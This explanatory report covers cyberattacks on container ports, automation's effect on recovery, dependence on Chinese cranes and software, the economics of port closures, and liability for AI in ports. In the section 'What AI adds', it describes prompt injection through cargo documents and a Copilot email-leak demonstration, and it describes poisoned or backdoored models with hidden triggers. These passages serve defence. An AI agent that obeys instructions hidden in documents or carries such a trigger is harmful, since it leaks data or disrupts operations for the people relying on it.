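| | Maersk, June 2017 | Nagoya, July 2023 | DP World Australia, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Computers across the company, including its terminals | The operating system shared by five container terminals | The company disconnected its own network after finding an intruder |
| How long work stopped | Days at the worst-hit terminals | About 56 hours | About three days |
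| How it resumed | Staff rebuilt the network in about ten days | Terminals reopened one after another | All four ports reopened, then cleared a backlog |

NotPetya, the malware that hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, so Maersk was probably not its intended target. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Port Cyberattacks, 2011-2023* traces port disruption in South America and much of Africa to this one attack, which spread through the network of Maersk's terminal company. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. He said volume had fallen by only 20% in the meantime because people handled the rest by hand.

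At Nagoya, Japan's largest port, staff tried to start the port's computer system at about 6:30 a.m. on 4 July 2023 and found a ransom message. The port kept its gates shut but let its main contractor load and unload ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ransomware Attack Stops Container Operations at Japan’s Nagoya Port* (2023). India Seatrade News reports that the system was working again at 7:30 a.m. on 6 July. The first terminal did not reopen until around 3 p.m. that day, according to ASIS International's *Japan's Busiest Port Restarts Operations*, probably because staff still had to recover lost data.

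DP World, which handles about 40% of Australia's container trade, found an intruder in its systems late on 10 November 2023 and disconnected its port networks from the internet. A senior director said the company could still unload ships, according to The Conversation's *Major cyberattack on Australian ports suggests sabotage by a foreign state actor*, but lorries couldn't collect the containers. The title's suggestion of foreign state sabotage was early speculation. Work resumed at 9 a.m. on 13 November, according to ASIS International's *Cyberattack Disrupts Operations at Four Australian Ports* (2023).

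Disconnecting was a reasonable gamble. If disconnecting loses three days of work and staying connected risks a ten-day rebuild like Maersk's, disconnecting loses less time on average when the chance of a rebuild is above 30%. An operator that can disconnect one terminal at a time can reasonably act on a weaker suspicion, because it loses less work.

### Did automation make the damage worse?

Automated machinery didn't cause any of these three stoppages, since conventional terminals, where people drive the machines, stopped too. NotPetya hit both Maersk's automated terminal at Maasvlakte 2, in Rotterdam, and a conventional one near Mumbai. One of Nagoya's five terminals uses automated guided vehicles, and DP World's Brisbane terminal has automated yard cranes, but in both cases conventional terminals lost the same software and also stopped.

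Automation may still make the recovery slower. When a cyberattack hit South Africa's state-owned port operator, Transnet, in July 2021, its terminals switched to manual operation. Daily Maverick's *Transnet lifts force majeure on ports after operations normalise following cyberattack* (2021) describes them as running blind and at risk of losing goods, with lorries queuing at the gates, but some cargo kept moving. A terminal whose AGVs accept jobs only from a central computer can't keep even some cargo moving by switching to manual operation. If Nagoya and DP World published how many containers each of their terminals moved on each day of their outages, researchers could measure how much difference automation made.

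### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Transnet suffered another attack on 4 December 2026. It found malware in a terminal operating system and isolated the system, which disrupted all five of its container terminals, according to Cyprus Mail's *South Africa’s Transnet declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident* (2026). On 6 December, while still restoring its systems, Transnet declared force majeure, a legal step that suspends contractual obligations because of events outside a company's control. It gave "prolonged system downtime" as one reason, according to Infobae's *Empresa estatal portuaria de Sudáfrica invoca "fuerza mayor" tras un ataque cibernético* (2026). Terminals stopped processing ordinary containers but continued with refrigerated ones, and hauliers had to send other lorries away, according to Blueconomy's *Sudafrica*. People drive Transnet's cranes and yard vehicles, so automated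 machinery did not cause this stoppage either.

The attack on Santos, Brazil's largest port, had much less effect on cargo. It began on 6 November 2026 and took down the port authority's computers, internet and electricity in the administrative area. The authority said in Meia Hora's *Porto de Santos* (2026) that ships and lorries kept moving. The terminals belong to separate companies with their own systems, which probably protected them. But UKNIP's *Port of Santos IT Outage Sparks Ransomware Attack Fears* (2026) reports that port operators noticed slower cargo handling and that the failure reached the electronic controls at the public gates.

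A cyberattack on 4 August 2026 caused a system-wide outage at North Carolina's ports, and the gates opened at 8 a.m. the next day with a warning of delays, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina’s Three Ports*. Yeni Şafak's *US ports face surge in cyberattack attempts, Financial Times reports* adds that staff processed cargo manually for a time. In March 2026, ransomware encrypted cargo-management databases at the port of Vigo in Spain, according to BeyondMachines' *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Digital Operations at Spain's Port of Vigo* (2026).

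The severity of an attack can be hard to establish afterwards. The authority that runs the port of Ancona, in Italy, said it lost about 2% of its data in an attack in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Adriatic Port Cyber-Attack by Anubis Sparks Warning Over Maritime Security Risks* (2026) reports that the security company Resecurity described crippled operations and rerouted ships. Both accounts may be biased, since the authority has a reputation to protect and Resecurity sells security services. Public ship-tracking records for those days could show whether any ships changed course.

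The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of the danger. The Port of Los Angeles blocked 120 million attempts in August 2026, nearly twice its monthly average in 2023. That is about 45 a second, so nearly all of them must be automated probes such as password guesses. The Coast Guard's count of maritime cyber incidents, which rose 17% in a year, is more informative, though better reporting could explain some of the rise.

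An attack on one software supplier could reach many ports at once. In October 2026 an extortion group called n0n listed 38 maritime organisations it claimed to hold data from, including shipping lines, terminals and the crane maker ZPMC. The Maritime Executive's *Massive Cyber Attack Threatens Release of Data from 38 Maritime Companies* reports that the security company Cydome suspects the data came from a shared system linked to the maritime software provider CLT. Nobody has confirmed this. The group reportedly also claimed to have broken into systems at T2S, a supplier to Santos, but investigators have not established a link to the outage there. Data theft doesn't stop cranes by itself, but the stolen data appears to include terminal configurations, which could help someone plan a later attack.

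### What AI adds

These attacks used familiar methods such as ransomware and fraudulent emails. AI can make these methods faster, and terminals that use AI also have some new weaknesses.

The speed matters because publishing a fix for a software flaw also tells attackers where the flaw is. Suppose a terminal installs updates every *T* days, because each one interrupts work, and attackers need *a* days after a fix appears to find a way of exploiting the flaw. If fixes appear at random times and *a* is less than *T*, the terminal's average exposure per flaw is:

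*E* = (*T* − *a*)² / 2*T*

If a terminal installs updates every 90 days and attackers need 60 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, each flaw leaves the terminal exposed for an average of 5 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the average exposure rises to 40 days. The terminal would then have to update about every 19 days to bring the average back to 5. Suppliers can also use AI to find flaws, but their fixes protect a terminal only once it installs them.

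False position data is an established problem at sea. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, and the maritime data company Windward blamed interference with satellite navigation. Officers can check a suspicious position against the radar and the view from the bridge. A driverless terminal vehicle that navigates by satellite needs an equivalent check, such as lidar or a count of its wheel turns. These checks easily catch a sudden jump in position, but a gradual error is harder to spot. Navigating by magnets in the pavement avoids this weakness, which is a reason to keep some of them. False position data is also feared at terminals, but none of the port attacks described above used it to mislead a vehicle.

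Attackers could also tamper with a learned model before a port installs it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that someone could corrupt the training data or hide a trigger in the model, which would then work normally until the trigger appeared. They present this as a danger to infrastructure in general, not as something that has happened at a port. Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss a hidden trigger because they are unlikely to include it. A separate program that checks every plan would still protect the port.

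Prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text, threatens only systems built on language models. Conventional software reads the weight on a cargo document as a number and ignores the rest, but a language-model agent also reads the cargo description and may follow instructions in it. In 2025 the company Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, leak data in this way. Ports would be a risky place to use such agents because outsiders write nearly all the documents a port handles. A port could reduce the risk by having a separate program extract the fixed fields, such as weight and destination, and keeping the free text from any agent that can change bookings.

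### Losing control without an attack

Durban Gateway Terminal escaped the December 2026 malware because it runs its own systems, but it was already badly congested. Its new operating system, the American-made Navis N4, had caused productivity problems. Blueconomy cites estimates that supply chains were delayed by up to 20 days and expects congestion to continue into early 2027. Seneweb's *L'exploitant des ports sud-africains déclare un cas de force majeure* also links the delays to the new system. The software change disrupted the port for far longer than most cyberattacks do, as one did at Felixstowe in 2018.

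A port depends on a supplier if replacing the supplier would take longer than the port can work without it. That time varies with the type of product. A crane can run for months after its maker stops supporting it, until it needs a part that nobody else sells. Installed software can run until something it handles changes, such as a customs form. A service on the supplier's own servers can stop the same day the supplier is attacked, goes bankrupt or is ordered by a government to stop.

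### Chinese cranes in American ports

Chinese companies dominate the supply of quay cranes. Van der Poel (2026), in *STS 2025 order book & trends*, counted 197 deliveries to deep-sea container ports in 2025. Chinese companies made more than 80% of them, and the state-owned manufacturer ZPMC alone made almost 70%. ZPMC (2026) says its equipment has gone into more than 70% of the world's automated terminal projects.

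In September 2024 two committees of the US House of Representatives published an inquiry into these cranes. ZPMC had made nearly 80% of the quay cranes in American ports. The committees found cellular modems on ZPMC cranes at some of the ports, and said that the ports had not asked for them and that the contracts did not mention them. ZPMC had also repeatedly asked for remote access to cranes, according to *Why China hawks care so much about cranes* (Axios, 2024). The committees concluded that ZPMC "could, if desired, serve as a Trojan horse" (quoted in Schuler, *House Committee Warns of Chinese Cranes Threat to U.S. Port Security*, 2024).

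The words "if desired" show that the committees were alleging a capability, not reporting an act of sabotage. The committees said the modems were meant to collect usage data, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, points out that their report does not specify the exact nature of the modems. The public therefore can't tell from the report whether the modems could only count lifts, which would be a privacy problem, or could also send commands to the crane's controller, which could stop work.

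ZPMC denied in a filing that it posed a threat to US security, according to TheBlaze's *Chinese crane company at center of espionage probe denies posing threat*. The American Association of Port Authorities has said that it knows of no security breach caused by a crane at a US port. The association isn't neutral, because its members buy the cranes and would have to pay for replacements. A government planning sabotage would also save it for a crisis. The lack of known breaches is therefore weak evidence of safety. An independent laboratory could provide better evidence by taking a modem off a crane, recording what it sends and receives, and publishing the results.

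Ports can reduce the risk without knowing what ZPMC intends. In its advisory *2025-006-Worldwide-Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2025), since replaced, the US Maritime Administration warned that some cranes can be controlled and reprogrammed remotely, depending on their configuration. It told ports to separate crane networks from other systems, monitor every connection, keep offline copies of the controllers' programs and have suppliers install updates in person where possible. These steps would also help protect against criminals and against flaws in cranes from any other country. The main drawback is slower repairs, since technicians have to travel to faults they could have diagnosed remotely.

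Replacing the cranes would take much longer. If 80% of a country's cranes are Chinese, their ages are evenly spread and each lasts 20 years, 60% would still be Chinese five years after the country stopped buying them. Supply from outside China is also limited. On van der Poel's figures, manufacturers outside China delivered fewer than 40 cranes in 2025, while North America took about 20 and Europe and the Mediterranean took 48. Those manufacturers could have supplied North America, but not both regions without building more.

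### Who supplies the software

American companies have long dominated the market for terminal operating systems, so in software China has depended on the United States more than the reverse. China's transport ministry said in May 2026 that ending foreign companies' "monopoly" would relieve its port industry's "greatest pain point" and save terminals tens of millions of dollars, according to The Straits Times. Shanghai's port group already uses its own system at Yangshan phase IV.

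China has also begun to export port software. China Merchants Port, a state-backed operator, has replaced the non-Chinese system at Paranaguá, in Brazil, with its own, which it also uses at terminals in Sri Lanka, Greece, Italy and Turkey. The Chinese company Westwell supplies driverless trucks used at Felixstowe. AidData, an American research group, found that China had provided $4.8 billion in financing for equipment at 69 ports in 47 countries since 2000.

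Isaac Kardon, who studies China's maritime strategy at the Institute for Defense Analyses, told Reuters that such dependence could let Beijing apply economic pressure, spy on rivals or cripple trade in a crisis. A Chinese terminal running American software has much the same reasons to fear what Washington could do. A second supplier from the same country would protect a port if the first went bankrupt, but not against an order from that country's government. The port could protect itself better by owning its data in a format that another system can read and by rehearsing the switch, though Felixstowe and Durban show how hard switching is even with a willing supplier.

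### The collapse of LOGINK

LOGINK was a Chinese state platform for sharing data on ships and cargo between ports, customs authorities and hauliers. USCC's *LOGINK* (2022), a staff report for a commission that advises Congress on China, described the risks of the platform's spread. American officials feared that Beijing could use the platform to learn competitors' volumes and prices, or to track arms shipments. Congress barred the Pentagon from contracting with organisations connected to LOGINK.

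Public evidence suggests that LOGINK, China's logistics data platform, had less reach abroad than its agreements with foreign ports implied. A 2025 advisory from the US Maritime Administration said at least 24 ports worldwide had cooperation agreements with LOGINK. But Reuters found that a 2017 agreement with the Portuguese port of Sines had no significant outcome, and that one with Rotterdam's data system never got past exploratory talks, as reported in NDTV's *US Said China Was Priming A Trade Superweapon. Then It Vanished*. Japan and South Korea, which had exchanged data with the platform since 2010, said they shared ships' arrival and departure times and loading and unloading information, but not details of the cargo's contents. A LOGINK official told the US government in 2024 that the platform lacked the capacity to collect sensitive commercial information. Outsiders can't check that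 claim because LOGINK never disclosed exactly what it collected.

By then LOGINK was failing. It had stopped paying its dues to an international association of port data systems, and its website went offline around the middle of 2024. The company behind its operations hub has faced at least 39 court claims, worth about $1.3 million in total, and its offices appeared abandoned when a reporter visited in September 2026. LOGINK's retreat coincided with American pressure on its partners, but Reuters could not establish the cause. In June 2026, China's transport ministry still wanted to connect the platform to more domestic data.

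Japan lost its access without notice, and its officials could not reach anyone in China to ask why. The loss did little visible harm, because the service mainly supplied information that ports could get elsewhere. If a port lost its terminal operating system in the same way, it would have to work by hand, as Transnet did in 2021, until it installed another.

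## What happens when a port stops working

Whether a stoppage harms people outside the port depends on how much cargo the port carries, how much of it other ports can take, how long customers' stocks last and how fast the port catches up after reopening. A modest port whose customers have no other route can be more critical than a busy one whose neighbours have room for its cargo. At Port Hedland, an iron ore port in Western Australia, a berth comes free about every four hours, according to *"Sail Fast, Then Wait" in First-come, First-served Port Queues* (2026). Closing it for three days would hold up about 18 ships, and a mine whose only railway ends there would have to stockpile its ore.

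### From waiting ships to idle factories

When a port closes, arriving ships anchor outside and export containers pile up in the yard. Trains and lorries then have nothing to collect and nowhere to deliver. *Impact of the Ripple Effect on the Resilience of Multimodal Container Port* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) simulates how this disruption spreads between ocean ships, smaller feeder ships, railways, lorries and the yard.

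The delay also spreads to other ports. Devetak, Verschuur and Klimek (2026), in *Adaptive rerouting reshapes impacts of maritime chokepoint disruptions*, modelled 35,954 ships moving among 1,651 ports. When they simulated a 20-day closure of the Suez Canal, Rotterdam's arrivals fell only after the canal had reopened, because the missing ships would not have reached Rotterdam before then. Late ships also miss their later calls, so ports far from the closure lose some traffic too.

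A delivery delay stops production at a factory only when it outlasts the factory's stock. If deliveries stop for three days, a factory with ten days of parts keeps running, while one with two days of parts is idle for a day. A single missing part can stop a whole production line, so the lost output may be worth far more than the late container. Shops run short in the same way, though they can often sell something else.

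### The Ever Given and the Dali

Two accidents show how large the effects of a closure can be, though AI had little to do with either. In March 2021 the container ship Ever Given ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal. In March 2024 the Dali lost power and hit a bridge in Baltimore, and the collapse killed six people and blocked the port's shipping channel. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the power failure to a loose signal wire.

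The Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal for six days, and more than 430 ships had to wait, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Blockage of the Suez Canal, March 2021*. The canal normally takes about 50 ships a day, but it handled more than 100 on its busiest days after reopening. The queue was gone by 3 April, about five days after the ship came free.

The best-known estimate of the damage is $9.6 billion a day. Clark (2021) explains that it comes from rough calculations by the shipping journal Lloyd's List, which valued westbound traffic at $5.1 billion a day and eastbound traffic at $4.5 billion. The $9.6 billion is the value of the goods held up, most of which arrived later.

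Allianz's *The Suez canal ship is not the only thing clogging global trade* estimated that the canal's closure cost $6–10 billion a day and that each week of closure would cut annual trade growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Insurance Journal (2021) gave the same dollar range per week. The daily figure fits the growth estimate better, because world goods trade was then about $18 trillion a year, and 0.2–0.4% of that is $36–72 billion for each week of closure, or $5–10 billion a day. But only about $67 billion of goods would normally have passed through the canal in a week, so Allianz was treating at least half of the delayed trade as lost for the year.

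Researchers who added up the actual costs of delay got a much smaller figure. The University of Gothenburg's *The cost of the Suez Canal blockage* describes a study of 69 delayed or rerouted ships in Maersk's fleet, which put the loss at $89 million. Holding the delayed stock accounted for $76 million of that. The researchers priced 44,574 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide at $100 each, or about $4.5 million in total. That leaves about $8.5 million for fuel, crews and the ships themselves.

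The cost of holding stock is typically the value of the goods multiplied by a yearly rate and the length of the delay. At 15% a year, goods worth $1 billion cost about $2.5 million to hold for six days.

The university says that Maersk had a third of the commercial ships affected, but 69 of 430 is only about a sixth. Scaling up by either share gives a total of roughly $270–550 million, at most 1% of the $58 billion implied by six days at $9.6 billion a day. The scaled-up total leaves out factories that stopped for lack of parts, so the full loss was probably higher.

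Baltimore's closure lasted much longer. *Impacts of the Baltimore Bridge Collapse on Access to Its Main Port*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, lists the stages of the reopening. Salvage crews opened a shallow channel for tugs and barges after six days, and a small container ship entered after a month. Regular commercial services could return on 20 May, and the channel was fully open on 11 June.

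Other ports took Baltimore's containers. The port had handled 1.1 million TEU in 2023, about a tenth of the combined volume of New York–New Jersey and Norfolk. Schuler (2024) reports in *East Coast Port Dwell Times Unaffected By Diverted Baltimore Containers* that five weeks after the accident, containers were spending no longer than before at the main substitute ports overall. gCaptain's *Baltimore Bridge Fallout to Extend Coast to Coast in Cargo Shift* had quoted a forecast of delays that "could last months".

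The diverted containers stayed in Norfolk for a median of about five days, compared with 2.7 days for all containers there, according to SupplyChainBrain. Importers who rarely used Norfolk had no contracts with hauliers to collect containers there. Spare capacity therefore has to include lorries as well as cranes and yard space. Some cargo was harder to divert. Cars need large parking areas and specialised workers, and overseas buyers of Baltimore's coal had to wait or find another supplier.

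Timing also limited the harm. American ports were understaffed and congested with ships in 2021 and 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Bridge Collapse to Cause Logistics Headaches, Not Supply Chain Crisis* (2024). The same accident in those years would probably have done more harm, although Baltimore's share of traffic was much the same.

Loss estimates for Baltimore vary as widely as those for Suez. Russell's *Port of Baltimore Closure may result in $10 billion of lost trade* covers the period to 13 May. The port would normally have handled about $10.6 billion of trade in those seven weeks, so the estimate appears to count nearly all of it as lost to Baltimore, including cargo that went through other ports. Daraius Irani, an economist at Towson University, put the lost economic activity at $10–15 million a day, according to Michigan Public (2024). That is 5–7% of the value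 of the port's daily trade.

IMPLAN, a company that models how lost business in one industry reduces purchases from others, expected the collapse of the FSK Bridge to have a negligible effect on the American economy because cargo would shift to other ports. It estimated that Maryland could lose $550 million over 30 days, or about $18 million a day, according to The Glittering Eye's *More on the Economic Impact of the Collapse of the FSK Bridge*.

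Cargo figures for 2024 support IMPLAN's distinction between Maryland and the country. Baltimore's foreign cargo fell by 12% that year, from 52.3 to 45.9 million tons, according to the Maryland Port Administration's *2025 Foreign Commerce Statistical Report*. The other ports in the region handled 14 million tons more than in 2023, over twice what Baltimore lost. Some of that increase was ordinary growth, but the region didn't run short of port capacity. Baltimore's cargo recovered to 50 million tons in 2025.

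Verschuur, Lumma and Hall (2025), in *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints*, also distinguish disrupted trade from lost trade in their study of 24 straits and canals. They count trade as lost only if stocks run out before the delay ends. They expect closures and restrictions to disrupt $192 billion of trade in an average year but to cause only $10.7 billion in economic losses, not counting the effect of higher freight rates.

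These results are reassuring about one port closing while its neighbours stay open. They are weaker evidence about a software fault or cyberattack that closes several at once, as happened to the five terminals at Nagoya. Devetak and colleagues found that closing Suez, Panama and Malacca together did little more damage than the sum of the three separate closures, but ships in their model could still sail around all three. If Baltimore and Norfolk had closed together, neither could have taken the other's traffic. A port choosing a substitute should therefore check whether the two share a software supplier.

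### Clearing the backlog

Suppose a port handles 10,000 containers a day and closes for three days, and none of its cargo goes elsewhere. It reopens with a backlog of 30,000, while another 10,000 still arrive each day. Only its spare capacity can reduce the backlog. If *D* is the length of the closure and *u* is the share of capacity that the port normally uses, the time to recover is:

*t* = *Du* / (1 − *u*)

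| Share of capacity normally used | Capacity per day | Spare capacity per day | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12,500 | 2,500 | 12 |
| 90% | 11,111 | 1,111 | 27 |
| 95% | 10,526 | 526 | 57 |

A port that becomes more efficient recovers faster from a stoppage if it leaves the new capacity spare, but more slowly if it fills that capacity with new business. A terminal that goes from running at 80% of capacity to 95% earns more from the same cranes, but takes almost five times as long to recover.

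A busier port also leaves customers vulnerable for longer after a closure. The factory with two days of parts loses one day's production whether the port normally runs at 80% or 95% of capacity. If its delayed parts then arrive at the port's full rate, the factory needs eight days to rebuild its stock in the first case and 38 in the second. Another closure during that time would idle the factory sooner.

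Ports can sometimes handle ships faster for a short time than they can over the long run. *Measuring capacities in multimodal maritime port systems with anchorage queues* (Bagchi, Bathgate and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the port of Houston can handle 0.90 ships an hour over the long run but 1.41 in a short burst. About 0.79 ships arrive each hour, so a three-day closure would hold up 57 ships. Clearing them would take nearly four days at the burst rate and about three weeks at the sustainable rate. The burst rate is realistic because it roughly matches past recoveries from fog, but Bagchi and colleagues don't know how long the port can sustain it.

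Their simulation also shows how a port can lose this reserve without anyone noticing. With 20% fewer pilots, Houston's long-run capacity stayed at 0.90 ships an hour, so the cut would seem to save money without reducing capacity. But the burst rate fell to 1.23, which would lengthen the recovery from 3.8 days to 5.4.

A reliable reopening date also reduces the harm, because ships can decide whether to wait or go elsewhere. In the model by Devetak and colleagues, the world lost the equivalent of 4.62 normal days of ship arrivals when all three waterways closed for 50 days. Announcing the reopening date at the start cut the loss to 3.78 days. A port with a software fault may be unable to give such a date, as happened at Felixstowe in 2018.

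### Working by hand

A port falls behind more slowly if it can do some work by hand. If the port in the example handled a fifth of its normal volume by hand during the closure, its backlog would be 24,000 containers instead of 30,000. At 95% use, the port would clear it in 46 days instead of 57.

Machines that still have cabs are the easiest to return to manual work, as with the straddle carriers that Auckland kept after abandoning automation. Remotely operated quay cranes already have human operators, but those operators need a working control room and network. If either fails, nobody can operate the cranes designed for Duqm from on board, because they have no cabins. Staff can steer an automated yard crane from a remote desk, but each crane then needs its own operator. Automated guided vehicles are the hardest case, because the terminal would have to clear them out of the way and then bring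 in tractors, trailers and drivers.

Yangshan phase IV has 121 yard cranes and 155 automated guided vehicles. At Tianjin's ratio of one person to six yard cranes, about 20 people could supervise all the cranes. Operating all of this equipment by hand could take 121 crane operators and 155 drivers on each shift, or about 1,100 people in four crews, which is more than any terminal is likely to keep in reserve.

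A fifth of that staff, about 55 people a shift, might be enough to move medicines, food and urgently needed parts. If all four crews practised one shift in every 20 to keep up their skills, the practice would use as much labour as 11 full-time jobs. The terminal would also have to buy and maintain the tractors. Sharing drivers and vehicles with a conventional terminal nearby would be cheaper, but a strike or a storm could stop both terminals.

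To work manually, staff also need a list of where the containers are. A terminal could save a copy of this list outside its main network every hour. At 10,000 container moves a day, the copy would be wrong for about 400 containers at most, and staff could search for those.

An automated terminal could test its fallback by having staff run one yard block by hand for a shift, without the usual software. It could then record how many containers they moved, how many people the work required and how many container positions they recorded wrongly.

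### Would an automated port recover faster?

Automation might still help a port through a strike, a pandemic or a storm, since all three can keep workers away. The case is strongest for a pandemic, because one person can supervise several yard cranes from a distance. But an infection in a shared control room could keep specialists who are hard to replace off work, so the terminal would need a second control room with a separate team.

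An automated terminal employs fewer dockworkers, so managers have fewer jobs to cover during a strike. But it still needs people on the ships, at the quay cranes and in the repair shop, and a small group of technicians could stop the whole terminal. Automation may therefore shift bargaining power from dockworkers to technicians without making strikes less harmful.

If a port has power and undamaged equipment after a storm, automated cranes could start before all the workers can return. Superstorm Sandy damaged berths, cranes and transformers at the port of New York and New Jersey in 2012. *New York State Climate Impacts Assessment Chapter 09* reports that the port stayed closed to most large ships for three to five days and that some repairs took more than a year. Automation would not have repaired the berths, and workers would have had its sensors and networks to check as well.

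Once work resumes, an automated terminal that already runs around the clock cannot add hours to catch up. A conventional terminal that normally works 16 hours a day could raise its capacity by up to half by adding a night shift, if it can find the staff. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that after the Baltimore accident, the Port of Virginia opened one of its gates an hour early to take more lorries.

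Recovery may also be limited by factors outside the terminal. In the Houston simulation, slowing cargo transfer at container terminals by 20% reduced the port's burst rate by 3%, while having 20% fewer pilots reduced it by 13%. Faster container cranes would do little for Houston's recovery, but most of its ships are tankers, so a container port could differ. The fairest test would compare automated and conventional terminals in the same port after the same closure, counting the containers each handled per day until its queue cleared.

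Spare capacity helps after any kind of closure, but a terminal owner has little reason to keep much of it. The owner pays for idle cranes and reserve drivers every day, while much of the benefit goes to factories and shops that have no contract with the terminal.

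## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

Those factories and shops usually can't make the terminal pay for a closure either, because in many legal systems a business can't claim compensation for income lost in an accident that didn't damage its property.

### A fire between two berths

Suppose a terminal uses a language-model agent to assign ships to berths. A software company built the agent on a model rented from a developer. The agent puts a ship carrying ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode in a fire, beside a ship unloading fuel. The planner on duty approves the plan without noticing the problem. Fuel leaks and ignites, the fire injures two dockworkers, and the port closes for three days.

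| Party | What it controlled | What it might answer for | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal operator | Whether to use the agent, and what checks followed | Injuries to workers and damage to the ships | It followed the supplier's instructions |
| Software supplier | The agent's rules, tests and screens | A defect in the agent, or a broken contract | The terminal never supplied a separation rule |
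| Model developer | The model's training and documentation | A defect in the model | It didn't know the model would plan berths |
| Planner | One approval | Carelessness, mainly to the employer | The screen didn't show the cargo |
| Port authority | Harbour rules and emergency plans | Failing to enforce those rules | The terminal chose the berths |

Blame would depend on the cause of the error. If the terminal never gave the agent a separation rule, the terminal is mostly at fault. If it did, but the supplier's software applied the rule only to cargoes on the same ship, the supplier is more to blame. If the model received a correct rule and did not follow it, the developer may share the blame, but the terminal and the supplier would still have to explain why no separate program checked the plan. Investigators could tell these cases apart only if the terminal had kept the rule, the code, the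 model version and a copy of what the planner saw.

The planner may get more blame than is fair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person like this a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. If the planner had 30 seconds to approve the plan and a screen that listed only ships' names, the approval did little to protect the terminal, though it gave the terminal someone to blame. Employers generally have to pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work, so the planner would be more likely to lose the job than to pay damages. Gross carelessness could still be a crime.

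### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns.
3. The machine itself can't be held responsible.
4. For some of the harm it does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

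Sharma and Pursiainen make a milder claim, that autonomy in infrastructure blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners.

The fire is a poor example of Matthias's gap. Nobody could have predicted this particular plan, but anyone who runs a port knows that a planner might put incompatible cargoes together. Ports have separation rules because people make the same mistake. The terminal could have foreseen this kind of error and paid for a separate check, which is enough to make it responsible. A real gap would require a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect, after everyone had taken reasonable care. Even then, the law can impose strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof that they were careless.

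Friedman points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as an act by humans, so a spill caused by a ship's software alone might not count as pollution. But the convention's definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, which should cover an owner who sends the ship to sea.

A common reply to the gap argument is that operators stay liable whatever tools they use. The European Commission takes a similar view of who counts as an AI system's "deployer" and so has a deployer's duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's transparency guidelines define the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control of it. In the case of the fire, the deployer would be the terminal.

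This reply is right about who should answer first, but it can leave the party best able to prevent the harm without a reason to do so. That party may be the developer, since the terminal can't retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, says that leading developers routinely use business contracts to disclaim liability and shift it to their customers. It has drafted a model bill for US states that would make developers strictly liable and void contracts that force others to cover the developers' losses.

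The terminal may also have too little incentive to prevent such a fire. Suppose the fire has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 million, of which the terminal would bear $50 million. A separate check that halves the chance would prevent an average of $250,000 of harm a year, but save the terminal only $25,000. If the check costs $100,000 a year, its benefit to society exceeds its cost, but the terminal would lose money by buying it. Liability solves this problem only if the operator must pay for most of the harm.

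### Who would pay in Europe

The injured dockworkers will soon have a stronger claim in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable under the directive, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), so the supplier couldn't just refer the dockworkers to the model developer.

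The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) would do little for anyone else in the example. Only individuals can claim, and it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used solely for business. The terminal couldn't use it to recover the cost of a burnt crane, and a factory couldn't use it to recover a lost day's production. They would have to rely on contracts or on national laws about fault, which the directive leaves in place.

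National laws were also late. By September, three member states had written the directive into national law and twelve more had drafts (Baird, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain is only consulting on a similar change, and the consultation closes on 14 January 2027.

Italy has gone further with a decree in force since 30 September 2026, described in Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. It lets people harmed by AI rely on a presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly. The decree also makes it a crime to omit required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life. Whether that crime could apply to the port fire depends on how the AI Act defines "high-risk".

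### The AI Act barely reaches ports

The AI Act imposes its main safety duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on high-risk systems. Its critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not name ports or shipping. The law is narrower than the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which gives "transport" as an example.

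The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow the category further. They exclude waterways from "road traffic" and cover only road authorities and operators of traffic systems that a government has named as critical. They also exclude software that only optimises operations. The berth-planning agent would fall outside the category on all these grounds. However, one of the Commission's examples is a system that helps prevent collapses by detecting heavy objects on vulnerable bridges and quays. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

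Port software could still be high-risk under another category. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists tools that allocate tasks to employees among those that may qualify. A system that assigns jobs to dockworkers based on their past performance could therefore be subject to stricter rules than one that decides which ships berth side by side.

Cranes and automated guided vehicles come under the EU's machinery law. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from most of the Act's direct high-risk rules, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission must add the relevant safety requirements to the machinery law instead. Ship equipment and road vehicles have their own approval laws.

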